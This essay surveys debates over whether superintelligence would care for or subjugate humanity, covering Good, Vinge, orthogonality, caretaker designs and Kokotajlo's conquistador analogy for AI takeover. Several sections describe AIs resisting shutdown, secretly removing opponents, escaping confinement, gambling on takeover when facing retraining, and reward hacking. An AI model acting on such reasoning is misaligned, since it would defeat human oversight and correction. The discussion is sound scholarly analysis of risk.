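# Benevolent machine caretakers or human subjugation and extinction: the two futures expected after the singularity, and the analogies used to argue for each

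## What the singularity is and the two futures expected from it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress so fast that human affairs become unpredictable and cannot continue as before. The idea centres on a superintelligence, a machine or collection of machines that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiating, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everybody.

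People who expect superintelligence disagree about how humans would fare. Optimists expect it to treat people well, either by its nature or because its makers can ensure that it does. Pessimists expect that a superintelligence built using current approaches would subjugate, displace or kill people. Many fear a takeover, in which machines suddenly or gradually gain control of the world's resources and institutions against human wishes. No such event has happened, so both camps rely heavily on comparisons with familiar cases, such as the Spanish conquest of the Americas, the treatment of animals, or a mother and her baby.

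### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The worry is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. But most later writers start from an argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided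 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many who quote the passage leave out this condition.

Even if a machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down instead of accelerating.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, prints a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then eighty-two, suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over. He still believed in the explosion but had given up on the proviso.

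The word "singularity" became common largely because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that "awake" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

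Vinge doubted that the two obvious safeguards, locking the machine up and building rules into it, would work. He compared a confined machine to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He also argued that rules strict enough to work would leave the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that human competition would favour the rival. This second argument holds only if the rules reduce the machine's ability considerably, and Vinge did not estimate the reduction.

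The outcomes Vinge described range from physical extinction to what he called a possible golden age. He thought extinction might not even be the most frightening possibility, since minds of roughly human ability might instead survive as components inside larger machines, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. In the golden age, people become their own successors, live as long as they like, and secure "benign treatment" for those who choose to stay unaltered, perhaps even letting them feel they are in charge. Vinge presented this as what people would ask for if they could shape the event, not as a forecast.

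### The outcomes people expect

Later writers have filled in the ground between Vinge's extremes. Roughly in order of how much people keep, they describe:

- Caretaker rule, in which a superintelligence governs and does it well. In a version by the physicist Max Tegmark, the machine abolishes poverty and disease, but it also forbids weapons and rival machines and watches everybody.
- Pampered dependence, in which people live comfortably and decide nothing of importance. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested in 2015 that becoming the robots' pets would be good for the human race. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself in People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, treats a comfortable and powerless humanity as a reason to slow down.
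- Life on a reserve, where machines keep some people much as people keep endangered chimpanzees.
- Servitude, in which machines find human or human-like minds useful and put them to work.
- Extinction, whether because machines kill people deliberately or because they use up what people need to live.

People could also lose influence without violence, though this is as much a way of reaching other outcomes as an outcome in itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need human labour and thought, and that this need disappears once machines do the work better. People might then stay rich while machines make the decisions ("relative" disempowerment), or struggle to feed and house themselves in a booming economy because machines outbid them for land and energy ("absolute" disempowerment).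 This could happen without any machine plotting against people, and making each system do what its owner wants would not prevent it.

The relative version is hard to tell apart from pampered dependence, and there is no sharp line between the absolute version and extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. That is fair, but nearly everyone who takes the singularity seriously assumes the same.

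### What would a superintelligence aim at?

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or people in general, want. Small failures are easy to find. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can count on a clever enough machine to align itself by understanding right and wrong better than people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends,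 and a search for good plans can serve any end. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so although it removes one reason for comfort, it does not by itself give any reason to think that the machines people actually build will have bad goals. Bostrom also claimed that a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. That claim looks less secure now that developers train systems on an enormous amount of human writing. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence that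 such a model understands the moral objection, though a system can describe a value accurately and still fail to act on it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the basis of the thesis. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, and that scenarios in which knowledge and values vary independently are therefore unrealistic. Even if this is right about animals, it does not obviously help the optimists, since a leopard's intelligence is bound up with values that do not include the antelope's welfare.

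A related claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would all seek resources, security and freedom from interference, because these help with nearly any goal. Bostrom's sand-counter, for instance, has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people, because it can't count while it is off.

How much follows from this is disputed. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading defences do not establish it. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even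 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

The example is a good one, but it assumes an agent that already cares about those other things, and whether a superintelligence would is the question. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model to reach a middle position. He concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains some truth but often predicts little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. The idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a superintelligence might well be one of them.

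### Why the two camps are not mirror images

Hardly anyone on either side thinks machines are simply kind or cruel. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into "extinction", "replacement" and "dominance" doctrines, the last of which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to keep it under control.

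Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers will solve alignment. Many pessimists think a good future is possible if somebody does, but object that developers are racing ahead without having done so. Many optimists attach the same condition and expect developers to meet it, as Good did in 1965. Not everyone accepts the condition, and some optimists think intelligence itself tends towards benevolence. Someone who does accept it can argue on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is among the best-known people warning of human extinction, and he has also proposed a way for machines to end up caring for people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most famous optimist, expects people to merge with their machines, which would partly remove the question of how one will treat the other.

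The camps also disagree about what would count as success. Under the dominance doctrine, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could leave most of the world at the mercy of whichever government owned it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes handing the future over to AI even if the AI is aligned, so on his view the caretaker future should be avoided too. He grants that strong forces would push towards a handover and that every known alternative also looks bad.

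### Those who expect no singularity, and how near others think it is

Some people reject the idea of a singularity. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that conventional computers cannot have minds like ours. Others accept that machines could think but expect diminishing returns, because improvement in most technologies speeds up for a while and then levels off. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning authors, half of the respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. People would still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

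Vinge took this possibility seriously and described what its signs would be. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design work that further progress required. The automation, at least, is now under way. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly thanks to AI. This is the feedback that Good's argument requires, though it is not yet an explosion.

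That report changed the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

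Other well-informed people are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that the superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027. Mother Jones reports that most people even in the AI safety community think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000, and Vinge's window has four years left.

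### Arguing by analogy

Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and offered the rise of humankind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things. An argument by analogy takes a known source case, such as the conquest of Mexico, matches its relations to those of an unknown target case, here a world with superintelligence, and infers that something true of the source will also be true of the target. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that bears on whether the conclusion carries over. For example, people design and train their machines, whereas the Aztecs did not make the Spaniards. An analogy can be a good source of ideas even when it proves little, so *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia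 of Philosophy, distinguishes using an analogy to suggest a hypothesis from using it to justify one.

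## Machines as benevolent caretakers

Most writing about kindly machine rulers is fiction, verse or thought experiment. A couple of AI researchers have sketched designs they thought somebody might build, but nobody has built one. These works therefore can't show that machines will be kind, but they do record what people who want kind machines hope for. Those people disagree a good deal about who would make decisions, what people could still do and what the machines would forbid.

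### Caretakers in fiction

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, supercomputers known as the Machines run the world economy. In the retelling by Deseret News (2026), they have ended shortages, famine and unemployment. A human World Co-ordinator still governs, and human managers carry out the Machines' instructions. Then small errors appear, and a few managers lose their jobs. The Co-ordinator suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines are causing the errors themselves. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that it would come to harm without them. They are therefore quietly removing their opponents from positions of influence.

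Calvin thinks this is wonderful. It is also an early example of instrumental convergence, since a machine with an entirely kind goal gains a reason to protect its own position and hide it from people.

Later optimists borrowed a phrase from the title of Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace." In the poem, people give up work and return to living among the animals while computers watch over them. It mentions no government or rules, and readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan meant it sincerely.

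The most detailed fictional version is the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people spread through the galaxy, which the novelist Iain M. Banks describes in *A few notes on The Culture*. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its habitats. Anyone may propose a vote on anything. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and machines carry out the result. Humans who take a turn in public office act more like liaison officers than ministers. The Culture has manners instead of laws, though a murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing. People may leave, but they lose the Culture's technology, and its diplomatic service supervises their arrival wherever they go.

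Democracy is more limited on the starships, where the Mind more or less is the ship. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers ask for a detour to see a supernova.

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, Boris the Brave (2025) suspects that the Minds control far more than they admit. The Culture can grow children outside the body, so any citizen could raise and indoctrinate an army of clones. Nobody has overrun the Culture this way, and Boris infers that the Minds must be preventing it, openly or not. Banks has a milder explanation, a custom that each person bears one child. But custom alone seems unlikely to keep every one of trillions of citizens from raising children on a large scale.

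*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, who are all building AI, as declared admirers of Banks. Boucher and McAvan think his Culture novels help to excuse present-day authoritarian politics, because the Culture keeps a dirty-tricks service called Special Circumstances for cases where its principles get in the way.

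### Designs and thought experiments

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) offered a choice between an "AI Buddha", free to improve itself without limit, and an "AI Big Brother", a dictator built for stability that would keep the peace and stop people from making dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the Buddha. By the time he wrote *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he had "gradually and reluctantly" come to favor something much closer to AI Big Brother.

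The AI Nanny would stand about as far above people as people stand above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its makers would give it goals that included:

- abolishing disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods;
- preventing any technology that threatened its other goals;
- leaving its own goals alone and not rapidly changing its own intelligence;
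- avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

A machine nanny would leave people otherwise free to get on with their lives and to research what kind of singularity they want. Goertzel's case for building one rests on five premises. The first three are that halting technology is impractical, that technology lets ever smaller and less clever groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to police it. The other two are that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brings about a good singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

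The claim that a nanny would be much easier to build than a fully friendly superintelligence is doubtful. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel's own list supports their objection, because a machine that must avoid whatever a majority would oppose "if they knew" has to work out the hypothetical opinions of billions of people. That is nearly all of what a much more ambitious proposal requires.

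*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. What Fred would choose if he knew the facts is a simple case of what Yudkowsky calls his extrapolated volition.

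The machine acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the initial machine calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. The programmers do not write a list of forbidden acts. If humanity's extrapolated wish is to have no such machine, the machine replaces itself or switches itself off.

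Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it because he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a nice one, but he kept the basic idea. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main problems: the machine would be extraordinarily hard to build, and human values may not converge. If they don't, a machine that works as designed will do very little, which makes it safe but not very useful as a caretaker.

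In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible aftermaths of the singularity. In three of them, a kind or at least harmless machine is in overall charge. According to his interview with IEEE Spectrum, he put the scenarios to an online vote to get people thinking about what they want.

His "benevolent dictator" decides everything important, using its own subtle model of human flourishing. It divides the Earth into sectors for pursuits such as learning, art, pleasure and various religions, and people can at first move freely among them. Some acts are banned everywhere, and each sector adds its own rules. Anyone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. Everyone wears a device that can monitor, sedate or execute them.

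The "gatekeeper" aims only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves, and go as far as secretly erasing researchers' memories. It leaves everything else to people, even if they torment each other or die out. The "protector god" cares about human happiness, but it hides. It prevents disasters with nudges that look like luck (in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to have a stroke) and mostly lets people make their own decisions. To stay hidden, it must allow some suffering it could have prevented.

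### Abundance without a ruler

Other optimists want humans to merge with machines rather than be cared for by them. Kurzweil expects the merger to begin with tiny devices that link the brain to outside computers, and to continue until it no longer makes sense to ask which part is human.

Merging with machines may not keep humans safe. Tegmark points out that most AI researchers expect superhuman machines to come before enhanced human brains, much as aeroplanes proved easier to build than mechanical birds. The machines would then have to choose to wait for us. Goertzel reports a second objection from Hugo de Garis, who calculates that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of any hybrid would soon be negligible. Kurzweil thinks AIs will respect even the people who merge only a little or not at all, because humans gave rise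 to them. Tegmark replies that people owe their existence to their DNA and still use birth control, which stops that DNA from being copied.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) from Brautigan. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten. In his vision, governments and voters stay in charge, and he wants democracies to hold the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a similar future in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025). He proposes solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap and spreading it widely so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Society would set broad limits, and people would do what they liked within them.

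This future is harder to separate from caretaking than it looks. Near the end of his essay, Amodei suggests several ways people might live once their labour is worth little. One is an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to humans according to the systems' own judgement, itself derived from human values. Those systems would in effect be caretakers. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, widely shared superintelligence could slowly lead to a similar arrangement without anyone having proposed it.

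Amodei's next long essay on the subject, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), is mostly about the dangers that come before the future he hopes for. He still has that hope, but someone who reads only the 2024 essay will think he is more optimistic than he is.

### Would a wiser machine be a kinder one?

One argument for expecting benevolent machines is that intelligence itself brings benevolence. A reader who commented on Goertzel's 2011 article argued that above the human level, friendliness rises with intelligence, because anything else would be stupid. This argument needs four premises.

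1. Some things really are right or wrong, whatever anybody happens to want.
2. It takes intelligence to find out which, so a superintelligence would find out better than people can.
3. A mind that sees what is right will be moved to do it.
4. Doing what is right includes treating human beings well.

Yudkowsky once held a view of this kind. He writes that at sixteen, a mistake about how morality works led him to think an AI only had to be powerful and self-improving to be friendly. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

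The orthogonality thesis challenges the assumption that a machine that understands what is good will act on it. Tegmark illustrates the thesis with losing chess tournaments, where programs about as clever as ordinary chess programs try to lose. The example is weaker than it looks because the argument for benevolence is about minds that can ask whether their goals are worthwhile, which neither kind of program can do.

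A moral realist, meaning someone who accepts the first premise, can argue that moral philosophy is an intellectual task, so a superintelligence should be better at it than any human. A machine that could follow any mathematical proof but no sound ethical argument would have a very odd gap in its abilities. The realist can also point out that people once thought slavery normal, and that argument and experience helped to change their minds.

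The usual reply is that a machine could know what is moral without caring about it. An atheist can be an expert on canon law and feel no urge to obey it, and a machine might likewise know exactly what morality requires. The realist may answer that such a machine hasn't truly grasped the moral facts, because grasping them includes being moved by them. But then, as Bostrom points out, a superb planner might be unable to grasp them, so the machine's intelligence is no longer a reason to expect it to be moral. The history of abolition doesn't supply one either, because abolitionists were appealing to people who already had some capacity for sympathy, and whether the machine has any is the point at issue.

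Goertzel's 2004 essay takes a position between the two sides. He grants that reason can't choose ultimate values, since all reasoning starts from premises. But he suggests that some values are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many complex systems. If compassion is one of them, machines might arrive at it too. He admits that such attractors may contradict one another, and parasitism also recurs in nature.

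The same essay raises a problem for the last premise, that doing right includes treating humans well. Goertzel considered a principle of maximising happiness and growth, by which he meant the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. He concluded that a universe run on this principle would probably not keep humans, because they are far from maximally happy, so he added choice as a third value. A superintelligence could be wiser than people and act on a moral theory that serious people have defended, yet still have no reason to preserve us.

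Banks makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on moral facts. He thinks any real AI would find it mad and, worse, boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, because life is interesting only while there is something left to discover. If he is right, dull futures are less likely, but a curious machine might still keep people in a laboratory. Even in the novels, benevolence doesn't come from intelligence alone. Banks says the Culture designs its AIs to want to live and to understand, and Boris the Brave notes that many other superintelligences in the books don't share the Minds' values.

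Nobody can rule out that wisdom would make machines kind. But relying on this would be reckless, because all four premises must hold and the first test would be on an actual superintelligent machine.

### Can the builders put good values in?

The other reason for optimism doesn't depend on moral facts. It assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will want it to treat humanity well, that they can define this goal precisely enough for a machine, that they can make the machine pursue the goal even as the machine changes, and that nobody else will build a worse one first.

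Benevolence is hard to define. Yudkowsky objects to giving a machine any short list of moral principles, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list of ten leaves out nearly everything. A machine that followed such a list perfectly might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. He cites "With Folded Hands", a story about robots whose only goal is to protect people from all pain and danger. He thinks even this outcome is too much to expect from careless builders. A machine trained to make people smile would more likely cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

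Goertzel is relaxed about whether a machine would keep its goals. He says that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for selfish ones. Many pessimists would agree, and this worries them because a machine that keeps good goals will keep slightly wrong ones just as firmly. Goertzel proposes making the nanny open-minded about whether it has misread its instructions, though he concedes that it might misread that instruction too.

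He is less convincing on the builders' motives. They might secretly program the nanny to obey only them, and one of his reasons for thinking they wouldn't is that others would suspect it and torture them for the password. His better suggestion is to develop the nanny openly, through an international and democratic process, but this is hard to reconcile with the current race between companies and countries.

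AI might also acquire good values without anyone designing them properly. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes "Singularia", a world in which AIs act toward people "like benevolent gods", perhaps because of careful design or perhaps as a by-product of their human origins. The second possibility is serious because developers now train AI on human writing, but it depends on whether training instils values or only the appearance of them.

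That is where evidence for a caretaker future would have to come from. Goertzel offers technological trends and a survey of researchers at a 2009 conference, but these bear on whether powerful machines are coming soon, not on whether they will be kind.

Yudkowsky and Tegmark, two of the people who described such futures in most detail, have since campaigned against building superintelligence any time soon. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Both can still hold that a good outcome is possible in principle.

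### Kind rule is still rule

Tegmark expects many people to be unhappy even under a machine that rules well. Some want more children than its population policy allows, others want guns, and some scientists want to build a superintelligence of their own. People in one sector are outraged by what goes on in another. Any government faces complaints like these, but two others are specific to rule by a machine. People who wish that humans had more say in their future keep quiet because defying the machine would be suicidal. Many also come to find life pleasant but meaningless, since the machine has already made every discovery and will supply any improvement to anyone who asks.

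A machine might also decide to improve the morals of the people it rules. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence's ethics should ideally be better than ours, as ours are better than those of slave-owning societies. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, says he would feel safer under a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than under one that decides to think through morality for itself.

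Yudkowsky answers this well in his essay. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, most of whom, including abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had held a veto over the future, they would have used it badly. He therefore expects that even a very good future would horrify us in some way. But Davis has a point about the size of the gamble. The morality of 1700 permitted terrible things, but it did not recommend ending the human race. Goertzel's principle of happiness and growth shows how an ethics started afresh might recommend it.

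In Asimov's story, Calvin defends machine rule when the Co-ordinator protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. She replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of wars, weather and economic forces that it didn't understand. She is partly right, since people have never controlled history. But they have thrown out governments and repealed laws, and under the Machines neither would make a real difference.

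Goertzel doesn't deny that the nanny is "odious". He says that government is odious too, that people need it anyway, and that nobody has shown him a realistic alternative that is less so. But voters can remove a bad government, whereas Goertzel imagines somebody spotting a fatal flaw in the nanny just after it starts work, with no way to undo the mistake, and his entire answer is "Oops." He also stresses that nannies leave when the children grow up, but this one may not. He suggests launching it again if 200 years prove too few, and his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for one that holds off the singularity for ever.

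The claim that people are better off under a kind master has been used to defend slavery. Tegmark cites the American politician John C. Calhoun, who argued in the nineteenth century that Africans were better off enslaved in America. Tegmark uses this to warn about how people may justify enslaving intelligent machines, but the warning applies equally well to machines ruling people. The machines' assurance that people were flourishing would be poor evidence if people couldn't safely disagree.

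Yudkowsky took the objection more seriously than the others did. He saw it as a merit of his scheme that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god", since the machine would carry out people's own wishes, and he expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough. Yet he also said that if a hypothetical Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thought machines called for different precautions, because humans are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer yes or no. After launch, and until direct voting began, Fred's protest would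 count only as one input to the machine's model of him.

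## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a model of machine takeover

Some people doubt that a superintelligence could gain the power it would need to rule people, kindly or cruelly. An AI would start out in a laboratory, with no army and little money. They think it would need godlike abilities to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that history refutes this. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, is not a historian, and he had read little more than Wikipedia before writing the essay. His argument is still worth examining because it is clear and drew useful criticism from readers.

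### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way there Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital, and Cortés took him hostage.

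The expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez and added the survivors to his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. On 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala. By Kokotajlo's figures, when they returned the next year for the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

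Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised peace, asked for a meeting, slaughtered the emperor's retinue and took him captive. For months Pizarro gave orders to the empire through Atahualpa, then killed him. He allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

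The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Portugal wanted to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, sometimes against enemies with more cannon than he had. His assault on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous when he says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

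### What the conquests are meant to prove

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if:

- it has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power;
- its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better, but not that much better;
- it knows very little about the world when the conquest begins;
- it is disunited.

He infers that a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think. That is a modest claim. One real counterexample is enough to disprove that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such conquests succeed, and "occasionally" could mean one attempt in three or one in a thousand.

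The second item on the list is the hardest to defend. One of the essay's readers quoted a military historian who put Native American armies "thousands of years" behind those of the Old World. The decisive advantages were often old ones, such as horses, pikes and disciplined formations, and a Roman legion would have had many of them. Kokotajlo replied to a similar point about armour in a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He said that many Spaniards swapped their steel for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times.

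Kokotajlo also asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He doubts it, and infers that the Spaniards must also have had an edge in cunning, which he attributes to their experience of earlier conquests. His doubt is only an intuition, and a Tlaxcalan army with horses and steel might have done very well. "Not that much better" seems fair for the Indian Ocean but doubtful for Mexico and Peru.

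The essay addresses whether a takeover is feasible but gives no reason to think that a machine would want one. The conquistadors already wanted gold, land and status when they left Spain. A machine's goals would come from its training, so anyone who expects it to behave like Cortés needs a separate argument, such as instrumental convergence.

How easily an AI could take over affects whether it would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try faces a much more complicated choice. Kokotajlo's AI faces this choice because it could win without godlike powers but could also lose. If it expected to do reasonably well by cooperating, it might decide not to risk a takeover. So the conquests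 make it easier to imagine weaker machines taking over, but less obvious that they would try.

A cautious machine might still gamble if it was already in trouble. Cortés had disobeyed his orders, and winning an empire was his best hope of a pardon. An AI that expected its makers to retrain it or switch it off might reason the same way. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that an AI might also act in haste if it foresaw rival AIs overtaking it. The essay states the assumptions behind its version of the analogy: alignment fails, no single AI gets far ahead, and several AIs have conflicting interests.

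### How much did smallpox do?

Several readers, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity, and on Barnett's reading of the historians, these mattered far more than technology or strategy. He noted that Africans did have immunity, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. If he is right, the conquests give people worried about AI a reason to fear engineered pandemics, but are little evidence of what a small force with a modest edge can do.

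Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic helped Albuquerque, and that the Spaniards faced such long odds that disease could not have made up the difference. If disease destroyed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, he argued, an invader outnumbered ten thousand to one would still be outnumbered a thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo partly conceded and added a caveat to the essay, limiting the conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

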